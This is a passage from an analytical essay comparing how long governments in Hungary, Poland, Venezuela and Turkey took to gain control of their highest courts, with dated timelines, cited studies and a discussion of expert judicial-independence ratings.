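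The cut in ordinary judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 had a much wider effect. It came into force in January 2012 and forced out about a tenth of those judges. In November 2012, 29 months into Orbán's term, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an abrupt change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary then replaced the cut with a gradual reduction to 65, and the affected judges could ask to return or take compensation.

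They did not recover their influence, however. Former court leaders did not get their leadership posts back, according to Bárd, Fleck and colleagues in *Systemic Infringements*, a study published by the Greens group in the European Parliament. Those posts probably mattered more to the government than the judgeships, since court presidents help decide who hears which case and who gets promoted. The ruling's legal ground contributed to this result, because a finding of age discrimination entitles individuals to a remedy but does not require a government to undo the change in who runs the courts. Bárd and colleagues also blame the lack of interim measures, which could have frozen the posts until the court in Luxembourg ruled.

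The government filled many of the gaps through the National Office for the Judiciary, which took over the administration of the courts in January 2012. Parliament chose its president, Tünde Handó, a judge married to a prominent Fidesz politician. She could influence appointments and promotions across the country. Bárd and colleagues describe how she cancelled competitions for posts and installed temporary court presidents of her choosing. A council elected by the judges was supposed to supervise her, but it lacked the powers and money to stop her. She held the office until parliament elected her to the Constitutional Court in November 2019.

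### Why the ordinary courts held out longer

Even with these tools, the government never gained the same hold over ordinary judges as over constitutional ones. The simplest reason is that there were far more of them. *Managing courts in competitive authoritarian regimes* (Hanelt and Vincze, 2025) compares fifteen constitutional judges, whom a government can pick by hand, with about 2,500 ordinary judges in 139 courts. Replacing even half of the ordinary judges would have required a purge so large that an EU member state could hardly disguise it.

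The government also had little need to control every court. Vincze (2023), in *Schrödinger's Judiciary*, lists the kinds of cases that matter to those in power, such as cases about elections, the media, public procurement and major economic crime. Most of them arise in the Budapest area, where the central institutions are. Elsewhere, judges may work without outside influence, and the government can point to them as proof that the courts are free.

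For sensitive cases, the government relied on a smaller group of people. Hanelt and Vincze interviewed ten serving and former judges and five outside experts in 2022 and 2023. They found that court presidents rewarded cooperative judges with promotion and used administrative powers to punish uncooperative ones, though there were limits on direct interference in judgments. They acknowledge that their sample leaned towards critics of the system, but they used only information that at least two interviews confirmed. If a court still issued an unwelcome judgment, the losing side could file a constitutional complaint with the Constitutional Court, which has been able to overturn individual judgments since 2012.

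This helps reconcile two conflicting assessments. Bárd and colleagues claim that political will prevails at every level of the judiciary. SGI's *Horizontal Accountability*, a 2024 assessment of checks on Hungary's government, found that the lower courts still decided independently while the highest bodies came increasingly under government control. SGI's view fits the many everyday cases better, while Bárd and colleagues are closer to the truth about the few cases in which the government has a stake, although even there the interviews don't fully support "every level".

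Orbán took much longer to gain control of the Kúria's leadership than to capture the Constitutional Court. Parliament passed special rules that let constitutional judges move to the Kúria without the usual competition. András Zs. Varga, who had joined the Constitutional Court in 2014, became the Kúria's president in January 2021, more than ten and a half years after Orbán took office. The judges' elected council had objected to his appointment, and Bárd and colleagues note that he would not have qualified under the previous rules.

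Some attempts failed. The government planned separate administrative courts, which would have heard many of the disputes between citizens and the state, but abandoned the plan in 2019 after criticism at home and abroad. The judges' elected council also survived, and Freedom House reported that in 2022 observers considered it the country's last independent judicial institution. Liberties (2026), a European network of civil liberties groups, found only limited improvements in the justice system during 2025. One was higher pay for judges, but it was part of reforms that created new risks to their independence.

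## How long did it take in Poland?

The Law and Justice party (PiS) took over Poland's two highest courts at very different speeds. Julia Przyłębska became president of the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews statutes, 13 months after the government took office on 16 November 2015. Małgorzata Manowska became First President of the Supreme Court, which hears final appeals in civil, criminal and labour cases, 54 months after that date.

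| Date | Step | Full months in office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2015 | Parliament elects five judges of its own to the Tribunal | 0 |
| 22 December 2015 | Parliament passes the law that slows the Tribunal's work | 1 |
| 9 March 2016 | The Tribunal strikes down that law, and the government refuses to publish the judgment | 3 |
| 21 December 2016 | Przyłębska becomes president of the Tribunal | 13 |
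| July 2017 | President Andrzej Duda vetoes bills on the judicial council and the Supreme Court | 20 |
| December 2017 | Parliament passes revised versions of both | 24 |
| March 2018 | Parliament chooses the judges on the judicial council | 27 |
| July 2018 | The retirement law takes effect for Supreme Court judges | 31 |
| October 2018 | The EU Court of Justice orders Poland to suspend it | 35 |
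| May 2020 | Manowska becomes First President of the Supreme Court | 54 |

### Ten judges for five seats

The dispute over the Tribunal began before PiS took office. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's fifteen judges by simple majority for nine-year terms. Five terms were due to end in late 2015, three in November and two in December. In June the majority led by the Civic Platform party, which expected to lose the October election, changed the law so it could fill all five seats. The Sejm elected five judges on 8 October. It had a good claim to the three November seats, which fell vacant before its term ended, but the December seats belonged to the next Sejm.

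Duda, who had run for president as the PiS candidate, refused to swear in any of the five judges elected in October. In late November the new Sejm declared all five elections void, and on 2 December it elected five other judges. Duda swore in four of them overnight. Hours later, the Tribunal ruled that three of the October elections were valid and two were not, which entitled PiS to fill only two seats. PiS insisted on all five, so two people now claimed each of the other three.

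The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, let only the two undisputed PiS judges hear cases. The European Court of Human Rights supported his position in May 2021, more than five years after the disputed judges were elected. In *Xero Flor v. Poland*, it held that a panel containing one of them was not a tribunal established by law.

### The judgment that the government refused to publish

The law of 22 December 2015 introduced the thirteen-judge quorum, which Rzepliński could meet only by admitting at least one of the disputed judges. The Tribunal avoided the quorum by applying the constitution directly, and a bench of twelve struck the law down on 9 March 2016. Przyłębska and the other recognised PiS judge dissented.

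Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the judgment. Her government argued that the bench had ignored the new quorum and so had not produced a valid judgment. By that reasoning, parliament could protect any law about the Tribunal's procedure by making it impossible for the Tribunal to meet. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said that refusing to publish would violate the rule of law. According to Sobreira, the Tribunal held that the government had no discretion over whether to publish.

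For the rest of 2016 the Tribunal's judges remained independent, but the government ignored the rulings it disliked. The government had neutralized much of the Tribunal's power in less than four months. Its position was still insecure because other judges could choose to follow unpublished rulings, as the Supreme Court's judges resolved to do in April 2016. A Tribunal loyal to the government would remove that risk.

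### The change of president

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. In the weeks before, parliament had passed three more laws on the Tribunal, for a total of six since the election. The new laws created the post of acting president and required whoever held it to admit every judge Duda had sworn in. Duda gave the post to Przyłębska on 20 December. She admitted the three disputed judges and called a meeting to nominate candidates for the permanent presidency. The older judges refused to take part in the vote, and Duda appointed Przyłębska president the next day.

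PiS did not yet have a majority of the seats. According to the terms listed in the encyclopedia article *Polish constitutional crisis*, eight judges from earlier parliaments still had at least six months to serve, which left seven seats for PiS appointees. The eighth PiS appointee arrived in February 2017, after one of those eight judges left for the Supreme Court. If the event is dated by when PiS appointees became a majority, it therefore came at 15 months.

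The earlier date better measures effective control. The Tribunal hears many cases in panels of three or five judges chosen by its president, so Przyłębska could give an important case to a friendly panel even when friendly judges were not a majority of the full bench. She also sent the vice-president, one of the older judges, on leave for much of the time before his term ended in June 2017.

Outside observers agreed that control of the Tribunal had changed hands. *Return to Power* (Dodds, Joński and colleagues, 2024) says the Tribunal moved from paralysis to active support for the government in 2017. According to ESI's *Poland and the end of the Rule of Law*, the European Commission warned in December 2017 that the constitutionality of Polish laws could no longer be guaranteed by an independent tribunal.

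### The National Council of the Judiciary

PiS could not fill the Supreme Court in the same way. The president of Poland appoints its judges, but only from candidates proposed by the National Council of the Judiciary. Fifteen of the Council's 25 members were judges elected by other judges, so PiS needed to control the Council first.

In June 2017 the Tribunal ruled against the existing law on the Council, which gave Parliament a legal reason to change it. As Sobreira points out, the Tribunal objected only to the use of different election methods for different levels of court, not to the principle that judges should elect their peers. Parliament nevertheless transferred that power from judges to the Sejm.

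This took two attempts. In July 2017 parliament passed three bills. Duda signed one that let the justice minister replace the presidents of ordinary courts, and the judges' association Iustitia later counted 130 presidents and deputies who lost their posts under it. After large street protests he vetoed the other two, which would have retired every Supreme Court judge the executive did not choose to keep and put the Council under parliament's control. Duda then submitted his own versions, which parliament amended and passed in December. The Sejm chose the Council's fifteen judges in March 2018. Davies writes in *Hostile Takeover* that by May PiS directly controlled both the Tribunal and the Council.

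More than a third of Poland's judges voted in a ballot that Iustitia helped organise. Dodds and colleagues report that 3,346 of the 3,690 who voted thought the new Council was failing to perform its constitutional tasks.

### The retirement law and the EU Court

The new Supreme Court law lowered the retirement age from 70 to 65 and applied the change to sitting judges from early July 2018. This affected 27 of the Court's 72 judges, according to the European Commission. They could ask Duda to let them stay, but the law gave him no criteria for deciding. They included the First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term, fixed by the constitution, ran until April 2020. She refused to accept her retirement and kept coming to work.

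The Commission sued Poland in the EU Court of Justice. On 19 October 2018, about fifteen weeks after the law took effect for sitting judges, the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the law and return the judges to their posts. In November, parliament passed a law reversing the retirements, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. Dodds and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Court's order. In June 2019, the Court ruled in its final judgment that the original law had violated judicial independence.

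The judges fared much better than those in Hungary. This time the Commission had asked for interim measures and based its case on judicial independence rather than age discrimination. Gersdorf and her colleagues could therefore return to the same positions before the government had replaced them.

PiS kept the rest of the reform, including the new Council and two new Supreme Court chambers staffed through it. The Disciplinary Chamber could punish judges, and the Chamber of Extraordinary Control and Public Affairs could reopen final judgments. The EU Court acted more slowly against these changes. It ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work on cases against judges in April 2020, and imposed a fine of €1 million a day in October 2021 because Poland had not fully complied. Parliament abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in 2022. According to International IDEA, the Court did not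 rule until September 2025 that the Extraordinary Control chamber's decisions must count as void.

### The end of Gersdorf's term

The older Supreme Court judges kept resisting after the retreat. In December 2019 the Sejm passed what critics called the muzzle law, which threatened judges with disciplinary action for questioning the new appointments. On 23 January 2020 three chambers of the Supreme Court jointly resolved that judges nominated by the new Council should not hear cases. The Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS had already captured, suspended that resolution five days later and ruled against the Supreme Court in April.

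Gersdorf's term ended on 30 April 2020. The judges' assembly had to nominate five candidates, and Duda could appoint any of them. Włodzimierz Wróbel, a critic of the changes, received 50 votes, but Duda appointed Manowska, a former deputy justice minister who had received 25.

That vote suggests that judges appointed before the changes still outnumbered the new ones, so by the event-date rule, PiS had probably not captured the Supreme Court even after 54 months. PiS had gained the Court's leadership, which gave it influence over how the Court was run and who heard its cases. Freedom House's report on 2020 listed the Supreme Court among the institutions under the governing coalition's tight control, which seems too strong when so many of its judges were still opposing the government.

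### How a simple majority was enough

PiS and its allies held 235 of the Sejm's 460 seats, far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Tworzecki notes that Poland's parliamentary system, proportional elections and constitutional checks should in theory have protected it. PiS exploited two weaknesses in those checks.

Ordinary statutes, which a simple majority could rewrite, set much of the detail of how the courts worked. The Tribunal could normally stop a statute that conflicted with the constitution. Dodds and colleagues argue that PiS therefore had to disable the Tribunal before changing the constitutional order through ordinary laws.

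Other checks depended on officials performing usually routine duties. A judge takes the oath before the president, and the prime minister's office publishes judgments. When Duda and Szydło refused, the Tribunal had no practical way to compel them. Aydin Cakir found in *The varying effect of court-curbing* that relying mainly on informal measures erodes judicial independence more than relying on formal ones.

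PiS needed Duda's cooperation because overriding a presidential veto takes a three-fifths majority in the Sejm, or 276 votes if every member is present. His two vetoes in July 2017 delayed the laws by about five months, and his own bills then gave PiS most of what it wanted.

### Why the Supreme Court took four times as long

Part of the difference comes from where the count starts. PiS spent its first year on the Tribunal and did not introduce its Supreme Court bill until July 2017. Counted from then until Manowska's appointment, the Supreme Court took 34 months, still more than twice as long as the Tribunal.

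The Tribunal was also the easier target. Five of its fifteen seats fell vacant within weeks of the election, and the Sejm could fill them without anyone else's nomination. The Supreme Court had several times as many judges, and PiS had to take over another institution before it could choose new ones.

The EU was also better able to protect the Supreme Court than the Tribunal. The Commission had opened a dialogue with Poland about the Tribunal in January 2016, but it produced only recommendations. In February 2018, in a case about Portuguese judges' pay, the EU Court ruled that it could examine the independence of national courts that apply EU law. By then PiS had controlled the Tribunal for more than a year, but most Supreme Court judges were still in place.

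The dates when the two court presidents' terms ended also explain much of the gap. Rzepliński served until his term ran out in December 2016, and Gersdorf until hers ran out in April 2020. Both dates were fixed before the 2015 election. PiS tried to remove Gersdorf almost two years early but failed, so it gained her post no sooner than if it had waited. PiS still had to change the rules so that a loyal successor would follow each president, and for the Tribunal it finished doing so only days before Rzepliński's term ended.

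*The dual state of judiciary in Hungary and Poland* (Karolewski and Sata, 2025) describes a judiciary in which captured and independent parts compete within the same legal system. Poland's two highest courts fit this description from 2017 to 2020. The Constitutional Tribunal's support greatly strengthened the government's position, but it could not make Supreme Court judges obey.

### The government's case

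Jarosław Kaczyński, the PiS leader, said in January 2016 that his party was only responding to Civic Platform's unconstitutional election of Tribunal judges. Civic Platform had overreached on only two seats, and the Tribunal had already corrected this in its ruling of 3 December 2015. Dodds and colleagues also doubt Kaczyński's explanation because PiS had tried to influence the choice of the Tribunal's president when it last governed. A 2006 bill would have given President Lech Kaczyński, Jarosław's twin brother, a third candidate to choose from, presumably one backed by the six judges the PiS-led majority had appointed. He eventually picked one of the existing two. A second attempt failed when PiS lost the 2007 election.

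PiS had a better argument about the Council, which judges from higher courts dominated. Sobreira reports that in its last term before the change, only one member came from a district court, the lowest level. But parliament could have reserved more seats for district judges and let their colleagues elect them. The government pointed out that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its council, but Spain requires a three-fifths majority, which normally forces the largest party to negotiate. The Sejm could elect the judges by a simple majority if no list won three-fifths.

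The government said the lower retirement age brought judges into line with other workers. The EU Court rejected this argument because the change cut short the careers of sitting judges and Duda could exempt whomever he liked. PiS politicians also described judges as a closed caste that the public did not trust. Trust was already low, and it fell further, from 41 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent by 2018, during a billboard campaign that portrayed judges as corrupt.

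### What the experts recorded

V-Dem's questionnaire instructs experts to rate the constitutional court in countries that have one, so Poland's score for high court independence should describe the Tribunal. If the experts followed that instruction, the score should have stayed fairly steady in 2016, because Przyłębska was the Tribunal's president for only the last eleven days of that year, and then dropped sharply in 2017. The score for government compliance should already have fallen in 2016. If the experts rated the Supreme Court instead, the largest fall in independence should have come in 2020 or later.

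*Poland*, a short V-Dem analysis (Andreeva 2021), describes a substantial decrease in judicial independence since 2015, along with more court-packing and purges and a falling judicial constraints index. This supports a decline that began soon after PiS took office, but the analysis gives no yearly values or intervals, so it cannot show which year passes the score-date test.

Freedom House's separate expert ratings give a clearer sequence. They cover the whole judiciary on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2018* (2018) used an older scale where 1 was best, so its rating of 4.25 for 2017 becomes 3.75 here.

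| Year covered | Judicial rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.25 | |
| 2016 | 4.75 | −0.50 |
| 2017 | 3.75 | −1.00 |
| 2018 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| 2019 | 3.50 | −0.25 |

The rating fell by 1.75 points in total and first passed the halfway mark, 4.375, in 2017. These ratings have no published intervals, so 2017 is a half-fall year rather than a score date. Freedom House attributed the 2016 decline to the changes at the Tribunal. The larger fall came in 2017, the Tribunal's first full year under Przyłębska, which was also the year of the laws on the other courts. That fall came well before Manowska's appointment. The most likely V-Dem score date is therefore 2016 or 2017, and the experts seem to have been rating the Tribunal. For high court independence, 2017 is the better guess.

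The later scores are harder to interpret. Sobreira reports that the judicial constraints index had recovered to 0.77 after PiS lost power in 2023, but according to Dodds and colleagues, neither the Tribunal nor the Council had been reformed by the start of 2025. The new government's greater respect for the constitution could raise the index by itself. The independence question may add to the effect, because it concerns independence from whichever government is in power. A Tribunal full of PiS appointees could appear more independent by ruling against the new government, even if its judges had not changed.

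## How long did it take in Venezuela?

Hugo Chávez's allies replaced Venezuela's highest court less than eleven months after he took office on 2 February 1999. In August 2002 the new court refused to try officers who had allegedly led a coup against him. The government then enlarged the court and filled the extra seats in December 2004, 70 months into Chávez's presidency. After that the government stopped losing important cases. Scholars therefore disagree about whether capturing the court took about one year or nearly six.

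| Date | Step | Full months in office |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Voters agree to elect a Constituent Assembly | 2 |
| August 1999 | The Assembly declares a judicial emergency, and the Supreme Court's president resigns | 6 |
| December 1999 | The Assembly replaces the Supreme Court with a new Supreme Tribunal | 10 |
| December 2000 | The new parliament chooses the Tribunal's justices again | 22 |
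| August 2002 | The Tribunal refuses to try officers over the April coup | 42 |
| May 2004 | Parliament enlarges the Tribunal from 20 seats to 32 | 63 |
| December 2004 | Parliament fills the new seats | 70 |
| March 2005 | The Tribunal reverses its ruling on the coup | 73 |

### The end of the old Supreme Court

Chávez won the presidency without a majority in Congress, so he needed the opposition's agreement to change the 1961 constitution by its own procedures. He proposed that voters elect a Constituent Assembly to write a new one, which the old constitution did not provide for. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) describes how the Supreme Court gave way. Two weeks before the inauguration, one of its chambers allowed a referendum on the plan. In March the Court made Chávez consult voters on the rules for electing the Assembly too, but it let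 the referendum go ahead. His coalition then won more than 120 of the Assembly's 131 seats with about 62 per cent of the vote.

The Court had little public support. Several of its judges had links to the two parties that had long dominated Venezuelan politics. Lawyers across the political spectrum told Human Rights Watch, an international rights group, that justice in those years had often been for sale.

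On 18 August 1999 the Assembly declared a judicial emergency and set up a commission to assess judges. A divided Supreme Court accepted the Assembly's intervention. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in protest, saying that the Court had committed suicide to avoid being murdered. Iván Rincón succeeded her, and in October the Court endorsed the Assembly's claim to almost unlimited powers.

Voters approved the new constitution on 15 December. It replaced the fifteen-member Supreme Court with a twenty-member Supreme Tribunal of Justice, and the Assembly appointed the justices. Four came from the old Court, including Rincón, who became the Tribunal's president. Most of the justices had ties to the governing coalition, especially to Luis Miquilena, who had presided over the Assembly and was the most powerful figure in the movement after Chávez. Under the event-date rule, the appointments count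 as the capture because the governing side chose a majority of the justices without needing the opposition's consent.

The emergency also changed the lower courts. Between 1999 and 2003, 340 judges were dismissed, according to research cited by Garoupa and colleagues. By the end of 2003, about 80 per cent of Venezuela's judges were provisional and therefore easy to remove. In October 2003, a commission of the Tribunal closed an important administrative court and dismissed its judges after they had ruled against the government several times.

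### A majority that did not last

The appointments of December 1999 were temporary. The newly elected National Assembly chose the justices again a year later, and each received at least two-thirds of the votes, according to Human Rights Watch. Some opposition parties voted with Chávez's coalition. If the coalition needed their votes, the justices of December 2000 don't count as the government's under the event-date rule, and the majority the government gained in 1999 lasted only a year.

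Miquilena broke with Chávez in early 2002. Franklin Arrieche, a justice with links to Miquilena, came to lead a faction on the Tribunal that leaned towards the opposition, while Rincón led the faction that supported the government.

In April 2002 military officers briefly overthrew Chávez. The full Tribunal then had to decide whether two generals and two admirals should stand trial. Chávez publicly warned that he could have the justices replaced if they did not behave. In August the Tribunal nevertheless found too little evidence against the officers. Sobreira quotes Rincón's defence of the decision: "The constitution is not only to be used when it is beneficial to me."

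The government clearly cared about punishing men who had tried to depose the president, so this defeat is strong evidence that it did not yet have effective control of the full Tribunal. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri do not think the ruling meant that the government had lost the Tribunal, since Rincón still presided over it with the support of most of his colleagues, and they may be right about who ran the institution.

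The government's position was much better in the Constitutional Chamber, the five justices with the last word on constitutional questions. In October 2003 they interpreted the recall rules so that Chávez would stay in office if more people voted to keep him than to remove him. Some scholars read the constitution as also requiring his removal if the votes against him exceeded the votes that had elected him, as they did in August 2004. The Constitutional Chamber also overruled the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber, which had sided with the opposition over 876,000 disputed signatures on the recall petition.

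Judging by the Constitutional Chamber alone, there is therefore a good case that the government had captured Venezuela's high court well before 2004. But the government's hold was still fragile. When Arrieche challenged his removal from the Tribunal in 2004, the Chamber rejected his appeal by only three votes to two.

### Twelve more seats

The law of May 2004 made the government's control of the Tribunal much more secure. It added two justices to each of the six chambers. Parliament could now appoint a justice by a simple majority on the fourth vote if the candidate had failed to win two-thirds in the first three. The law also let a simple majority annul a sitting justice's appointment, which avoided the stricter procedure for removal.

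The law's supporters said the Tribunal had too many cases. Four serving justices and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. More judges might have helped those chambers, but the workload did not explain why all six needed them.

That June, Human Rights Watch (2004) warned that the law "will strip the Supreme Court of its autonomy", which implies that the organisation thought the court still had some. Its submission to the United Nations Human Rights Council, *Examen Periódico Universal de Venezuela* (2011), also begins its account of lost judicial independence in 2004.

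Parliament used its new power to remove Arrieche. Two justices of the Electoral Chamber who had regularly ruled for the opposition then retired early under pressure. The Constituent Assembly had chosen one of them, Alberto Martini Urdaneta, in December 1999, so the government could not count on everyone it had appointed that year.

These three departures and the twelve new seats let the government fill at least fifteen of the 32 seats, two short of a majority. The pro-government justices already on the bench gave it more than the two it still needed. One of the new justices was a legislator who had led the effort to enlarge the Tribunal. By Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri's count, only three justices on the Tribunal after the December appointments had shown support for the opposition. The government usually won six to one in the Constitutional Chamber, which now had seven members.

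In March 2005 the Tribunal reversed its decision on the coup and allowed new proceedings against people who had allegedly taken part. It was judging the same events as in 2002, so the change in its membership is the most likely explanation. The political scientist Javier Corrales, whom Sobreira cites, found that the Tribunal issued more than 45,000 rulings after 2005 and that none went against the government. Many of those cases must have been routine, but a court with any independence would probably have ruled against the government in at least a few.

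### The case for 1999

Garoupa and colleagues instead argue that the decisive break came in 1999 and that later reforms, including the 2004 law, only entrenched it. Their evidence is V-Dem's scores from 1960 to 2021, and they cite version 13 of the dataset.

They compare Venezuela with seventeen countries from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Equatorial Guinea. They leave out Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Nicaragua because their governments were close to Chávez and might have treated their courts similarly. But the remaining group still includes Argentina, where President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990 and obtained a deferential majority.

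The paper's simplest method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in Venezuela's average score after 1999 and subtracts the change in the other countries over the same years. The result is a fall of 3.65 points in high court independence (95 per cent confidence interval 2.95 to 4.34), which is very large on V-Dem's model scale.

A second method, synthetic control, compares Venezuela with a weighted average of other countries. Garoupa and colleagues choose the weights so that this average matches Venezuela's scores before 1999 as closely as possible, and then measure the gap that opens afterwards. For high court independence, the gap averages a little over 2.6 points. Several more elaborate methods give falls of between 2.9 and 3.3 points.

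They also check whether the result could be a coincidence. No comparable gap appears when they pretend that the assault happened in another country. If they instead pretend that it happened in Venezuela in 1991, the artificial and real scores stay close until 1999. These tests are strong evidence that Venezuela's courts lost a great deal of independence at some point after Chávez took office.

They are much less useful for choosing between 1999 and 2004, because most of the estimates are averages over two decades. Suppose the high court's score had stayed level until the end of 2004 and then dropped by 3.5 points. The loss would affect 17 of the 22 years from 2000 to 2021, so the average fall would be 17 × 3.5 ÷ 22, or about 2.7 points. That is slightly more than the synthetic control estimate, even though the score in this example didn't fall until 2005.

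Garoupa and colleagues' year-by-year estimates are more relevant, and they say these show an immediate and lasting deterioration from 1999. But in discussing the synthetic control results, they call the decline in the high court's independence "gradual yet consistent". A gradual decline could have begun in 1999 but not given the government full control until years later.

Another of their results suggests a slower fall. A difference-in-differences calculation that controls for the previous year's score gives a coefficient of −0.713. In a model of this kind, the coefficient normally measures only the initial effect, and the rest of the loss builds up over the following years. The text reports a fall of "71 percent", which seems to be the same coefficient misread as a percentage.

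The paper has other apparent errors. Its table of Venezuela's scores covers nine indicators, and for seven of them the values for 1997 and 1998 are identical to those for 1960 and 1961. The judicial constraints index, for example, is 0.651 in 1996 and 0.758 in 1997, the same as in 1960. Sobreira's figure for 1998, also from V-Dem, is 0.64. Somebody probably copied the early rows to the bottom of the table. If the mistake is only in the printed table, it does not affect the results, but if it is in the data, it makes Venezuela's courts look too independent just before Chávez took office and exaggerates their later decline.

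High court independence is not one of the seven repeated indicators. Its score fell from 0.653 in 1997 to 0.445 in 1998, the lowest value in the table. So in the last year before Chávez became president, the experts rated the old Supreme Court's independence as only slightly above the world average and already declining.

### The score date

Garoupa and colleagues print no yearly values for Venezuela after the 1998 baseline, so their table cannot show when the high court lost its independence. Sobreira reports that the broader judicial constraints index fell from 0.64 in 1998 to 0.32 in 2000 and reached 0.16 by 2004.

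The half-fall year was 2000 at the latest, however far the index fell afterwards. The index cannot go below zero, so the point halfway between 0.64 and its eventual low is at least 0.32, and the index had already fallen to 0.32 in 2000.

The score date also depends on V-Dem's uncertainty intervals, which Sobreira does not report. The 1998 and 2000 intervals would overlap only if they extended an average of at least 0.16 towards each other, which is a lot on a 0-to-1 scale, so the score date is most likely 1999 or 2000.

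This supports December 1999 over December 2004, but only for the judiciary as a whole. During those two years the Constituent Assembly overrode the existing constitution and its commission dismissed many judges. The index would have fallen steeply even if the experts had thought the new Tribunal fairly independent, much as Hungary's fell before Orbán captured the Constitutional Court. Hindsight may also have exaggerated the early decline.

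The December 2004 appointments cannot explain much of the second fall, to 0.16, because the new justices sat for less than a month of that year. The purge of the lower courts, the pressure on the Electoral Chamber and the removal of Arrieche are better explanations.

V-Dem's yearly scores for high court independence offer a sharper test of when the government gained full control of the court. If it had full control from the start, nearly all of the fall in the scores should appear by 2000. If it gained full control only with the new appointments, the scores should clearly drop again in 2005, the new judges' first full year. The 2002 ruling and the change after 2004 make the second pattern more likely.

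The government therefore took over the appointment of the high court in December 1999, but December 2004 is the better date for effective control. Chávez concentrated power despite this gap. V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.59 to 0.31 between 1998 and 2000, and Sobreira concludes that capturing the court helped to consolidate the new regime more than to create it.

### The Tribunal since 2005

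The government kept renewing its majority on the court. In 2010, as its popularity fell before a parliamentary election, it filled nine seats while it still had the votes to do so easily. In December 2015, after the opposition had won control of parliament, the outgoing members appointed another thirteen justices, some of them to replace justices they had induced to retire early.

The latest proposed date for the Tribunal's capture, 2015 to 2017, better describes when it was turned against the opposition, because it had already been compliant for a decade. From January 2016, the Constitutional Chamber issued more than a hundred decisions that prevented the opposition majority from making law.

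Parliament, again under the government's control, chose a new set of justices in 2022. About 60 per cent of them were already on the Tribunal, although the constitution limits justices to a single twelve-year term. Their new terms run until 2034. In January 2026, after United States forces seized President Nicolás Maduro, the Constitutional Chamber ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. In 2013, it had similarly given legal backing to Maduro's interim rule after Chávez's death.

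## How long did it take in Turkey?

The Justice and Development Party (AKP) governed Turkey for almost fourteen years before the Constitutional Court stopped reviewing the government's most important measures. The party took office on 18 November 2002. On 12 October 2016, three months after a failed coup, the Court announced that it would not examine emergency decrees. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the party's leader, became prime minister on 14 March 2003. Counting from that day would shorten every figure by nearly four months.

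| Date | Step | Full months in office |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | The AKP's Abdullah Gül becomes president and can appoint constitutional judges | 57 |
| July 2008 | The Constitutional Court comes one vote short of closing the AKP | 68 |
| September 2010 | Voters approve a larger Constitutional Court and judicial council | 93 |
| December 2013 | Prosecutors move against Erdoğan's circle for corruption | 132 |
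| February 2014 | Parliament gives the justice minister more power over the council | 134 |
| October 2014 | Candidates friendly to the government win most of the judges' seats on the council | 142 |
| February 2016 | The Constitutional Court rules for two jailed journalists | 159 |
| July 2016 | The mass dismissal of judges begins after the coup attempt | 163 |
| October 2016 | The Constitutional Court refuses to review emergency decrees | 166 |
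| April 2017 | Voters approve a presidential system | 172 |

### The judges who nearly closed the governing party

Turkey's senior judges and generals traditionally saw themselves as guardians of the secular state that Kemal Atatürk built in the 1920s and 1930s. The AKP grew out of a line of Islamist parties, two of which the Constitutional Court had dissolved, in 1998 and 2001. The new government knew the court could dissolve the AKP too.

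The AKP could not rebuild the courts at once, as Viktor Orbán later did in Hungary. Somer (2025) notes in *A Long Battle* that the party's 66 per cent of the seats in parliament fell just short of the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. Parties with less than 10 per cent of the vote got no seats, so the AKP had won its share with only 34 per cent of the vote, a weak mandate for remaking the state. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former constitutional judge, vetoed the party's more controversial appointments. The president also appointed the Constitutional Court's members, and for nearly five years the AKP could not add anyone to the bench.

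Sezer's term ended in 2007. The AKP had enough votes in parliament to replace him with Gül, but opposition members boycotted the ballot, and the Constitutional Court ruled it invalid because less than two-thirds of parliament was present. Erdoğan called an early election and won 47 per cent of the vote. The new parliament then elected Gül.

In March 2008 the chief public prosecutor asked the Court to dissolve the AKP for undermining secularism. Six of the eleven judges voted to close the party, but closure needed seven, so the Court cut the party's public funding instead. One more vote would have removed the elected government a year after its landslide victory.

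### The 2010 referendum

The AKP still lacked the votes to amend the constitution by itself, but it had enough to call a referendum if the president agreed, and Gül did. On 12 September 2010, 58 per cent of voters approved its package of amendments. The package combined changes to the courts with popular extensions of democratic rights, and voters had to accept or reject it as a whole. Somer thinks this divided the opposition.

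The Constitutional Court grew from 11 members to 17. Four of the six new seats went to substitute judges already serving there, so the AKP could immediately fill only two, both through parliament. The judicial council grew from 7 members to 22, with lower-court judges and prosecutors electing ten. The AKP's draft let each voter choose only one candidate, which would have given minority groups some of the seats, but the Constitutional Court struck out that limit before the referendum. The justice ministry's preferred candidates swept the election that October.

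Judged by appointments alone, the government had captured the Constitutional Court by the end of 2012, about ten years after it took office. By then Gül and the AKP's majority in parliament had chosen most of the seventeen judges. In *Yapısal Değişikliğin Türkiye Cumhuriyeti Anayasa Mahkemesi Kararlarına Etkisi*, a thesis on how the new membership affected the Court's decisions, Şener (2018) found that judges were significantly less likely to vote to strike down a law between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010. Some of them may simply have believed in deferring to parliament. Şener also found that a judge's general preference for activism or restraint began to predict votes only after 2010.

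But the enlarged Court later ruled against the government in cases that Erdoğan cared a great deal about. So for Turkey, the date when appointees became a majority is a poor measure of effective control.

### An ally inside the courts

Many of the judges and prosecutors who rose after 2010 sympathised with the Gülen movement, a religious network around Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. The movement and the AKP both opposed the secular establishment. Somer describes how the two allies used their appointees in the courts and the police to put officers and secular intellectuals on trial, mostly with fabricated or manipulated evidence. These judges were useful to Erdoğan while the alliance lasted, but they owed their careers at least partly to the movement.

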